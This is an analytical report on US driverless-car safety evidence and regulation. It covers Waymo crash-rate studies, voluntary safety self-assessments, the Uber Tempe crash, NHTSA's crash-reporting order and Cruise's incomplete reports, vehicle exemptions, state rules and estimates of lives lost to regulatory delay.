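The evidence came only after a company had run its cars for tens of millions of miles without drivers and published the total. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator to have done so, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues, published the first large comparisons in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), Waymo's cars had 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers over 7.1 million miles. Paddock had thought even 10 million miles too few. A 2025 follow-up covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

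Evidence from insurance claims is similar. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with people driving recent models with features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent.

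The first large independent check came in July 2026 from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) took its crash data from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The researchers began with 1,692 reports from all companies up to the end of 2024, which came to 977 incidents once they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads or under manual driving, or that were not really crashes, which left 736 they could assess.

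They then read the company's account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted 159 crashes that met this standard or might have. Of these, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles of driving. For comparison, they used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, which Waymo did not yet use.

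| Crashes per million miles, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68 percent lower |
| No injury | 0.86 | 2.35 | 63 percent lower |
| Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81 percent lower |
| Fatal | 0 | 0.02 | Too few miles to tell |

Waymo's overall rate was between 25 and 40 percent of the human rate, with 95 percent confidence. It was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in about half a million miles.

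Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64 remaining crashes. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often. An AV can eliminate much of its own driver's error and still be in crashes that other drivers cause, which is another reason the 94 percent figure was a poor guide to the benefits.

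Jang's study compares the kinds of crashes companies have rather than how many, so it can cover every company that reports crashes, including those that do not publish mileage. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, at 19 to 56 percent of the human share, depending on which incidents count as reportable. Collisions in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a much smaller share. These results cannot show that any company's cars crash less often, but they match the pattern in Waymo's crash rates.

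### Objections to the comparison

The definition of a crash could reverse the result. The federal reports include 372 driverless Waymo crashes on public roads in those years, or 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. But until June 2025 companies had to report almost any contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Doubling the human rate to allow for this gives at least 8 per million miles, so Waymo does no worse than people even when almost any contact counts as a crash.

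Judging reportability from the companies' own accounts can also miss crashes, because the accounts may not mention the police. Jang had a language model apply a similar test. In 46 percent of crashes where the report named a police agency, the model judged the crash not reportable because the company's narrative never mentioned the police. Teoh and colleagues checked their judgments against the police agency field, and their percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, while they counted 159. If Waymo's driverless crashes were undercounted in that proportion, its rate would still be about 64 percent below the human rate.

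The objection that Waymo drove on easier roads is harder to answer. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes, though the human records often lack a speed limit. Waymo also drove in only part of each urban area, and these differences could bias the comparison either way. Slow streets make severe crashes less likely, but Waymo's San Francisco cars drove in the dense city, while the human figure included the suburbs. Differences between cities matter little, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove changes the overall gap only from 68 to 67 percent.

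Empty cars make the injury figures look better because they have nobody inside to hurt. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had no occupants. Among all companies' crashes above a certain severity, Jang found that empty cars explained about 42 percent of the difference between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injured someone. The effect on Waymo's injury rate is smaller. If every Waymo car had carried passengers and hurt people as often as the occupied ones did, and if every crash with unknown injuries counted as an injury crash on both sides, Waymo's rate would still be about two-thirds below the human one. Teoh and colleagues add that exposing fewer people to crashes is a real benefit, unless the taxis put more traffic on the road.

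Average human drivers are also a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. A car can beat that average and still be less safe than it could be, as Teoh and colleagues say. But the average is the right benchmark for whether the cars reduce harm, because it represents the drivers whom robotaxis replace or meet on the road. A stricter benchmark is better for judging whether a particular crash was avoidable.

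Company authorship has mattered less since the IIHS study, but independent researchers still depend on Waymo for mileage figures. The 68 percent gap would disappear if Waymo had driven about 16 million miles instead of the 50 million it published. Insurance claims also help check the crash counts, because the people who file them have no reason to protect the company.

None of this extends to other companies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports University of Michigan tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about a thousand times as often as the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock had asked for alternative methods of this kind. Such tests can expose an unsafe system before release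 without billions of miles of driving, although passing them would not prove a system safe.

### What can be said about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash involving an AV in the federal reports up to the end of 2024, but Waymo's 50 million miles were too few for this to be strong evidence of safety. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and about a third of fleets driving that far would have had none by chance. By RAND's formula, the record ruled out only fatal crash rates more than about 2.7 times the human rate.

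Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and passed 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. Showing with 95 percent confidence that Waymo does better than the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles takes 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one and 285 million with two. Waymo's record of no fatal crashes ended in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. This counts as an involvement for Waymo under the method that produced the human figure, even though its car was not moving.

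At the pace estimated for the fall of 2026, Waymo has probably driven more than 300 million miles, so a careful count of its fatal crashes may soon be enough to compare it with the average driver. That count would not be enough to compare it with a sober driver on similar streets. Kalra and Paddock cite alcohol as a factor in 41 percent of fatal crashes, and excluding those crashes would raise the number of miles Waymo would need to drive without a death from 136 million to about 230 million. Measuring a modest difference in deaths still takes billions of miles.

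Injury crashes offer some indirect evidence about deaths. By early 2026, Waymo listed 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 262 expected from its human benchmark, and 5 with pedestrians, compared with 66 expected. Crashes like these also kill people, so a fleet that avoids so many of them probably causes fewer deaths, unless its rare mistakes are unusually severe.

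### Which advice on measurement held up

Kalra and Paddock's main recommendation held up. They told regulators not to rely on test miles alone, to use pilot studies before wide release, and to revise the rules on a schedule as evidence accumulated. If driverless cars had arrived in 2020, officials would have really needed this approach, because about 20 million Waymo test miles were far too few to judge the risk of deaths, and most were driven with a person at the wheel. Waymo's gradual expansion from Phoenix worked much like a pilot study and produced the first statistically useful results. But nobody had scheduled reviews of the rules, and the independent assessment came almost six years after the service opened to the public.

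The 10 percent threshold from *The Enemy of Good* did not hold up as a rule, because no official could have measured it in either scenario. It also turned out to be unnecessary. Google's cars already had 64 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in a 2017 IIHS study, so the company did not have to choose between releasing a barely better car and waiting for a perfect one. The broader point that regulators should not demand perfection has held up better. In July 2026, the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state safety offices, responded to new IIHS results by calling for "progress, not perfection" in *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often* (2026).

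The 2016 policy also asked companies to share test data so that government and the public could learn from it. This was sound advice in both scenarios, but it was too vague to produce the mileage figures that everybody needed. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require companies to report their miles by month and place, and to say whether a human was supervising. Such a rule would have been easy to follow in 2016, since companies already know how far their cars drive, and it would have been useful whenever the cars arrived. The IIHS counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can say whether that was many or few.

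## Did voluntary safety reports work?

Crash rates are weak evidence of safety until a fleet has driven a long way. Until then, the federal policy of 2016 relied on companies to describe in writing how they were handling safety. It suggested that these descriptions might become mandatory later, but they never did. In 2021, three years after a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes, but not safety plans.

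### From a signed letter to an optional document

In 2016, the U.S. Department of Transportation asked companies for a letter with a separate signature beside each of its fifteen topics, so that a responsible official would look at every one. Companies could add evidence, but they only had to state whether they met the guidance.

The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get approval from the White House budget office before collecting information from the public, so the department did not expect any letters until that process was over. A year later, the department replaced the whole policy.

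The 2017 version shortened the list of topics, but the change in who the reports were for mattered more. The 2016 letter would have gone to NHTSA's lawyers, and the agency could have asked for more detail. The new self-assessment was for the public, which had no such power. NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment Template* showed companies what to write, using an imaginary four-seat vehicle. Its crashworthiness section suggested summarizing crash simulations and physical tests but set no result that the vehicle should reach.

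Few companies published a voluntary safety report. By one count there were 16 in late 2019, when 62 companies held permits to test in California. In 2020 the figure was 23 out of 66 permit holders, according to FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety*. Ensar Becic, an investigator at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told a conference that year that some reports were detailed and technical, while others were "marketing brochures."

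In August 2026, NHTSA's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* index listed 26 companies, still including Ford and GM, although both had given up on robotaxis. A separate list named nine more, including Uber, Lyft and Argo AI, whose links NHTSA had removed because they no longer worked. Tesla was on neither list. NHTSA expects crash reports about automated driving from 67 companies a year, so well under half of the industry seems to have a current self-assessment.

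### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's self-driving software was on its second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was going 45 miles an hour when Elaine Herzberg, 49, began to cross the road ahead, pushing a bicycle, where there was no crosswalk. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructed what followed, and Streetsblog USA (2019) and Fortune (2019) reported further details from the investigation.

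| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | The software changes its classification several times and never predicts that she will cross the car's path |
| 1.2 | The software determines that the car can neither stop in time nor steer around her |
| About 1 | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | The alarm sounds |
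| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer left |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour |
| 1 second after | The operator brakes |

At 45 miles an hour a car covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds, and on a dry road it can stop within roughly 100 feet of braking hard, so the sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. But the software did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber had also designed it not to brake hard once a crash was imminent and relied on the operator to do so. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking as well. The operator was looking down at a phone. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

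The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and no effective defense against "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

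A letter in the 2016 format would probably not have prevented the crash. Uber could have marked that it met the guidance on detecting objects and on falling back to a safe state, and nothing in the form would have revealed that the software ignored jaywalkers or that nobody was checking that the operator watched the road. Finding those problems would have required a reader with the authority to ask questions.

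### What the investigators asked for

The NTSB (2019) recommended that December that NHTSA require anyone testing a developmental driving system on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment (H-19-47). It also recommended that NHTSA continually evaluate those reports and determine whether they included appropriate safeguards, such as adequate monitoring of the operator's attention (H-19-48). The board wanted Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review it before granting a permit.

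NHTSA declined to do either. NHTSA (2020) replied that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was "the best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement and asked the board to record this as an acceptable response.

NHTSA had a point that a company's precautions are hard to judge without standards. Becic said the investigators themselves kept returning to that problem. But H-19-47 only required companies to send in a report, which they could do without an agreed method of evaluation. Some precautions are also easy to check without deciding how safe the software should be. An inspector can ask whether anyone reviews the video of the operators and whether the car's emergency braking works while the software drives. Either question would have exposed a problem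 at Uber.

The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still describes the self-assessments as having "a very limited benefit", because they are voluntary and NHTSA does not evaluate them, so many contain little meaningful safety or technical information. The page gives closing dates for the recommendations to Uber and to the association of state motor vehicle officials, but not for the two recommendations to NHTSA.

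### The Standing General Order

Until 2021 NHTSA learned about crashes of automated vehicles "in an ad hoc manner", according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). It relied on news stories, calls from the police and companies that chose to get in touch. In June 2021 it issued the Standing General Order, which requires the companies it names to report crashes. NHTSA needed no new law or regulation, because the vehicle safety statute already allowed it to demand reports from anyone "by general or special order". The order covered crashes that a company learned of ten days or more after receiving it.

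The order covers automated driving systems, meaning Levels 3 to 5, and also Level 2 driver assistance. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The deadline starts running when a company hears an allegation, including from a news story or a lawsuit, whether or not it has verified the facts. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets these deadlines:

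| What happened in the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to the hospital, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Five days | Five days |
| A tow truck had to remove a vehicle | Five days | No report |
| Other property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | The 15th of the next month | No report |
| Smaller damage, where the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle | The 15th of the next month | No report |
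| Smaller damage, where another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The second amendment, which took effect in May 2023, introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as engaged (Walters and Watkins 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). The third, in force since June 2025, loosened the requirements. It abolished the one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, the monthly reports from companies with nothing to report, and most reports of minor bumps in which another car hit the automated one.

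Advisers to the incoming Trump administration had recommended scrapping the order, according to a Reuters story cited by Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products. In its response to the third amendment, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the new version did little about companies that underreport.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked for approval to collect the reports for another three years without changing the requirements. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) named 106 companies as subject to the order and announced a plan to turn it into a regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to cancel. Unless that happens, the current version of the order expires in April 2028.

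The burden on companies is small. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours and that the industry will spend 19,208 hours a year on about 9,600 reports and updates, down from 31,319 hours under the earlier rules. That is roughly 175 hours per company, or about a month of one person's work.

The reports let NHTSA follow up on individual crashes, look for trends and open investigations. The agency says reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. The reports also made independent research possible. The IIHS study of Waymo's crash rate and Jang's comparison of crash types across companies both started from this data.

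But NHTSA designed the order to give early warning of defects, and it has resisted broadening that purpose. In May 2026 it refused to add mileage to the reports, saying that this would change the program's focus and that it could ask a company for the figure during an investigation. It also rejected reports of near misses, although the 2016 policy had urged companies to collect and share that information. And it turned down proposals for independent verification, arguing that checking reports first would delay them and that it already compares them with police reports, news stories and complaints.

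The public sees even less. A company may claim that three parts of a report are confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) objected that the written account can be valuable for understanding how a crash happened. In September 2026, *The Next Web* described two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on (Popa, 2026). Tesla had redacted the reasons. NHTSA can read the redacted text, but researchers and state governments cannot.

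### What Cruise left out

The order's hardest test came on October 2, 2023, in San Francisco. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. The taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Many people at Cruise knew about the dragging by the next day, but the company's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision and omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it had learned of the rest from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

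On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The fines did not come until 2024, when the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates taxi services, fined the company $112,500, and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer reporting requirements. That November Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM, which had spent billions of dollars on Cruise, stopped funding the company's robotaxis the following month.

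The case shows that companies will sometimes leave out the worst fact even when the law requires a complete report. It is also the best evidence for making reports compulsory, because prosecutors had a specific false document to use only because the company had a duty to report. GM's self-assessment, listed on NHTSA's index, was a general description of how the company approached safety, and no self-assessment would have had to mention this crash.

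The fines, about $2.1 million in total, were too small to deter a company of GM's size. Cruise lost far more when a state withdrew its permits to operate. NHTSA could not do the same, because self-certification does not involve a permit. The omission came to light because several agencies had been in contact with Cruise and could compare what they had heard, so the reports worked best when someone had another source to check them against.

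### A new voluntary program

NHTSA returned to the voluntary approach on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, proposed a national program in which the agency would review companies' automated vehicles and the companies would report on them to the public. Vehicle makers, software developers, fleet operators and firms that combine the two technologies could all apply (Covington, 2025). Joining would be optional, but participants would have to submit information for NHTSA to evaluate. This was close to what the NTSB had asked for, except that the companies with the most to hide could choose not to join.

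The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), suggested changes that it said would encourage "robust participation". The program never opened. Basenor, a company that sells car accessories, reported in a blog post, *Trump Admin Orders NHTSA to Fast-Track National AV Rules* (2026), that NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026. In July 2026, NHTSA published a list of its work on automated vehicles since April 2025, which does not include the proposal.

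The agency has since turned toward rules. In the summer of 2026, NHTSA said it had begun developing standards for the competence of automated drivers, along with the first major update of its safety guidance since 2017. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) notes that the national strategy the Department of Transportation published in September creates no binding obligations. The standards are not close either. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rule agenda lists the planned first step as a request for comment on how to assess the safety of automated driving. NHTSA refused the NTSB in 2020 on the grounds that this question had no answer yet.

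### Was it right to start with voluntary reports?

A binding order can also be fast, although speed is the usual argument for voluntary measures and the 2016 policy relied on it. The letters had to wait for the paperwork review, while the 2021 order bound companies almost as soon as they received it. NHTSA could have issued a similar order in 2016, when companies were already testing on public roads.

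A better argument is that nobody in 2016 knew what a good safety report looked like. A detailed compulsory form might have made companies write about the wrong things, and asking for volunteers was an easy way to find out what careful companies would report. That is a fair reason to leave the content open, but it does not explain why NHTSA never evaluated the reports it received. If it had read and criticized 20 or 30 self-assessments in 2019 and 2020, it would have known much more about what to require, and might not still have been preparing to ask that question in 2026.

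People disagreed about how to measure the safety of driving software, but they could all tell whether an air bag had gone off or a person had gone to the hospital. Companies already had this information, and a rule could have required them to report it from the start.

Some people also argue that companies are more candid when reporting is voluntary. Since the 1970s, American pilots have confidentially reported their own mistakes to a NASA program. But in return, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it promptly, and NASA staff read the reports and warn others about hazards. Companies that published a self-assessment got no protection, and nobody at NHTSA judged what they had written. A frank self-assessment could only help their competitors and the lawyers of people they injured, so unsurprisingly some companies wrote theirs as marketing.

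The department had suggested that the letter might later become mandatory, which would have met many of these objections. But it named no date, number of cars or event that would trigger the change, and the decision passed to officials who preferred less regulation. They weakened the request in the first year. Herzberg's death gave them a concrete reason to strengthen it, but they chose not to. A voluntary start is a reasonable plan only if the move to the next stage doesn't depend on the goodwill of later officials.

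The optional self-assessment was barely worth adopting, whether driverless cars were three years away or ten. It was almost no burden and did a little good. The NTSB's version would have held up much better on either timeline. Companies test on public roads before they sell rides, so it is useful to make them explain their precautions to someone who can object, and more useful if driverless cars arrive late, because the testing lasts longer. Crash reporting would also have held up, because the amount a company has to report grows with the number of cars it has on the road.

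## Did the lack of a federal law hold the cars back?

Congress passed no law on self-driving cars, so NHTSA used powers it already had to create both the optional safety reports and the crash order. Existing federal law did stop a few unusual vehicles, but most of the cars that ended up carrying passengers needed no new law. Supporters of the 2017 bills still argue that Congress's failure to pass a law delayed driverless cars and led to avoidable deaths. That can be true only if federal law stopped companies from doing something they were otherwise ready to do.

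### The cap and the bills

A company can ask NHTSA for an exemption from a safety standard on any of four grounds. A small manufacturer can claim economic hardship. Any manufacturer can apply to try out a new safety feature or a low-emission vehicle, or because its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that complies. A car without a steering wheel usually needs the last kind of exemption, which has the cap of 2,500 vehicles a year and the two-year limit.

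In its 2016 policy, the U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged that the exemption cap allowed too few vehicles to produce enough data to judge their safety, and that the two-year limit made planning difficult. It floated raising the cap, which only Congress could do, to 5,000 vehicles a year for five years, or 25,000 in all, and suggested that NHTSA could require a company to share its data in return. It also warned that large-scale exemptions could replace ordinary rules as the main way of regulating cars.

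The 2017 bills went much further. The House version would have let each company make 25,000 exempted vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second and 100,000 a year after that. The Senate version started at 15,000 and reached 80,000 in the third year. Both would also have preempted state rules on the vehicles and required companies to send NHTSA safety reports. The bills failed, and the reports stayed voluntary.

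The House passed its bill without a recorded vote. In the Senate, a few members can block a bill if the leadership has no time for a long debate. In March 2018 five Democrats objected that the Senate bill would override state safety laws before any federal standard existed. Days later Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. Trial lawyers also wanted the bill to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. The sponsors offered changes and tried to attach the bill to other legislation that December, but both bills expired when the session ended a few weeks later.

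Some supporters of the bills blame the opponents' motives. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, accuses the bills' critics of arguing in bad faith and lists unions, trial lawyers and insurers among them. Carney's *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?* (2026) calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers do earn money from crashes, but the senators' objection was sound regardless of who made it. A state that gave up its own rules in 2018 would have received company reports in return, and in late 2026 NHTSA still has no standard for how well software must drive.

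### Cars that needed no permission

The U.S. Department of Transportation acknowledged in 2016 that an automated car of conventional design needed no special permission. Waymo took this route with Chrysler minivans and then Jaguars, and Cruise took it with Chevrolet Bolts. All of these cars kept a steering wheel and pedals, though nobody used them. Tesla also began its taxi service with conventional cars and, according to Fortune (2026), used only those in Austin and five other cities in Texas and Florida until September 2026.

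Waymo's history is the best evidence on whether the lack of a federal law held the cars back. Waymo needed neither an exemption nor a new law from Congress for the 20,000 Jaguars it had planned, yet its whole fleet was only about 3,800 cars in September 2026. Even if all of those cars had lacked steering wheels, the existing exemption would have allowed Waymo to build a fleet of that size in two years.

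### Cars that did need permission

NHTSA did not come close to its six-month target for simple requests with the main petitions for vehicles without manual controls:

| Company and vehicle | Petition | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, a Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel or pedals | January 2018 | GM withdrew it in 2020 | More than two years without a decision |
| Nuro, a small delivery vehicle with no seats | October 2018 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 | Over 15 months |
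| GM, the Cruise Origin, a shuttle with facing seats | February 2022 | GM dropped the vehicle in July 2024 | Over two years without a decision |
| Zoox, a taxi with facing seats | August 2025 | NHTSA granted it in July 2026 | 11 months |

NHTSA's promise did not cover complicated requests, and the agency could fairly reply that none of these were simple. But Nuro's was about as simple as such a request could be, because the vehicle was slow and carried only goods. NHTSA took 14 months just to publish GM's first petition for public comment, which starts the review.

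The slow replies did less damage than they appear to in the table. In July 2019 Cruise postponed the taxi service planned for that year because the cars needed more testing. When it started charging for driverless rides in 2022, it used Bolts with steering wheels. The Origin is a better example of harm from the delay. GM said giving it up would remove regulatory uncertainty, and also that a new version of the Bolt would cost much less to build. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, so a quick federal decision would not have saved the service.

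Zoox has the strongest complaint. It designed its taxi without manual controls from the start, so it had no conventional version to fall back on. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Zoox certified in 2022 that the vehicle met existing standards, NHTSA opened a probe, and the two sides remained at odds for about two years until Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. The company applied on August 22, 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules*. It began free rides in Las Vegas that September and had to wait until the following summer for permission to charge. That wait was less than a year, but the full delay could be longer, because clear rules in 2022 might have let Zoox open sooner.

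NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from parts of eight safety standards, including those on windshield wipers, defrosters, mirrors and brakes, until July 31, 2028. The cap of 2,500 vehicles a year has not restricted the company yet. Its fleet had 105 vehicles when NHTSA granted the exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026).

Until 2025, American start-ups also faced stricter rules than importers. Importers could quickly get exemptions to use foreign-built vehicles for research or demonstrations, and NHTSA exempted 347 vehicles for 295 projects in 31 states between 2016 and 2024. Carmakers that had already sold compliant vehicles by late 2015 could test noncompliant ones without asking. New American companies had neither option. NHTSA fixed this in 2025 by opening the demonstration program to American-built vehicles, which it could have done years earlier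 without Congress.

Exemptions also give NHTSA some control over companies that it would otherwise lack. Its grant to Zoox requires "Operational Authorizations", which NHTSA can expand as the technology matures. Waymo's much larger fleet faces no such condition because its cars have steering wheels. But NHTSA cannot use an exemption to demand better driving. Axios quotes the agency as acknowledging that it has "no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when it decides a petition. It can ask whether a car without a brake pedal stops as quickly as a car with one, but not whether the software notices a pedestrian in time. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) raises the worry that rules built around Zoox's progress will favor Zoox over later applicants.

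Tesla's Cybercab is the first vehicle for which the cap could matter a great deal. The two-seat car has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Elon Musk wants to build millions. On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number into paid service in Austin after certifying that they met every federal standard. NHTSA began investigating the same day whether Tesla had decided that some standards do not apply to a car like this. The agency estimated that about 1,000 vehicles were affected, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla has since answered the agency's 21 questions, but the public version of its reply contains no information, according to Rivers's *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (2026).

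If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, the company will not need an exemption, so the cap will not apply. If NHTSA rejects it, Tesla will have to apply for an exemption, change the car or wait for new standards. The missing law would hold back a large fleet only in the second case, about nine years after the House voted to raise the cap.

### What the states did

Supporters of a federal law also argued that fifty sets of state rules would slow the companies down. If so, the cars should have come first to the states with the lightest rules. Arizona fits this pattern, but other states do not.

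| State | What a driverless taxi company needed | First paid driverless rides for the general public |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | A written statement that its cars met certain conditions | October 2020, Waymo |
| California | Permits from the motor vehicle department and from the taxi regulator | June 2022, Cruise |
| Texas | No state permit until 2026 | December 2022, Cruise |
| Florida | No state permit | Early 2026, Waymo |
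| New York | Permission to test, with a person at the wheel | None by the end of 2025 |

California had the heaviest rules of any state with driverless taxis, yet the taxis began carrying paying customers there before they did in Texas, and more than three years before they did in Florida. In September 2026 more than half of Waymo's cars were in California. The state has many engineers, dense cities and customers who can afford the rides, and these advantages evidently mattered more than the heavier rules. The comparison is rough because companies do not choose cities at random, and lighter rules might have brought the cars to San Francisco a year or two earlier. New York has kept driverless taxis out altogether by not creating a permit for them.

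The 2017 bills might not have opened New York to driverless taxis, however. They would have preempted state rules on the vehicle but left licensing, traffic law and insurance to the states. R Street Institute argues that opponents' fears were groundless because the bills "left plenty of space for state action." But this weakens its claim that the bills would have spread AVs much faster, because a state could still have used many of its remaining powers to refuse driverless taxis.

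Preemption might instead have weakened the one regulator that stopped a dangerous operator. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023, citing the risk to the public and the company's misrepresentations about its cars' safety. If the bills had become law, Cruise could have argued in court that a state judging the safety of driving software was regulating vehicle performance, which only the federal government could do.

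Differing state rules matter more for trucks, because freight crosses state lines. In 2025 Aurora could haul freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston, but the same truck could not have continued to Los Angeles without one, because California still barred driverless trucks of more than 10,000 pounds. Chenoweth (2026) reports in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that several states were writing rules in August 2026, and that companies faced public wariness and lawsuits. A national rule would help trucks by removing differences between states, which don't affect a taxi that never leaves Phoenix.

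Some lightly regulated states have also become stricter. Texas, which had barred its cities from regulating AVs since 2017 and required little of companies, began requiring state authorization for driverless commercial service in 2026. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported the change after one Waymo in Houston tried to go the wrong way in a carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. Cities have less power than states and sometimes look to Washington for help. San Francisco did so in July 2026, after traffic jams on July 4 and the trouble during the power cut the previous December (DiFeliciantonio, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*, 2026).

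### Did the delay cost lives?

In the R Street Institute essay, Frazier and Thierer make the strongest claim about the failed bills, that earlier and wider use of AVs would have saved many lives. They count more than 278,000 deaths on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and accept that the bills would not have prevented all of them. They write of an "invisible graveyard" of people who die because a society hesitates to adopt something safer.

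The argument is right in principle, because people die when a safer technology is adopted late, even though nobody can identify them. Estimating how many deaths this delay caused is harder. A generous estimate assumes that the law passed, that companies built every car it allowed, and that the cars never caused a death.

The House bill would have let one company build at most 100,000 exempted cars a year. If each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 5 billion miles together. That is a taxi's mileage, a little below the pace of Waymo's California cars in the summer of 2026. At the 2023 rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 63 deaths over the same 5 billion miles.

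| Exempted cars on the road | Miles a year | Deaths human drivers would cause in those miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500, one year's production under existing law | 125 million | 1.6 |
| 25,000, the 2016 suggestion after five years | 1.25 billion | 16 |
| 80,000, the top yearly figure in the Senate bill | 4 billion | 50 |
| 100,000, the top yearly figure in the House bill | 5 billion | 63 |

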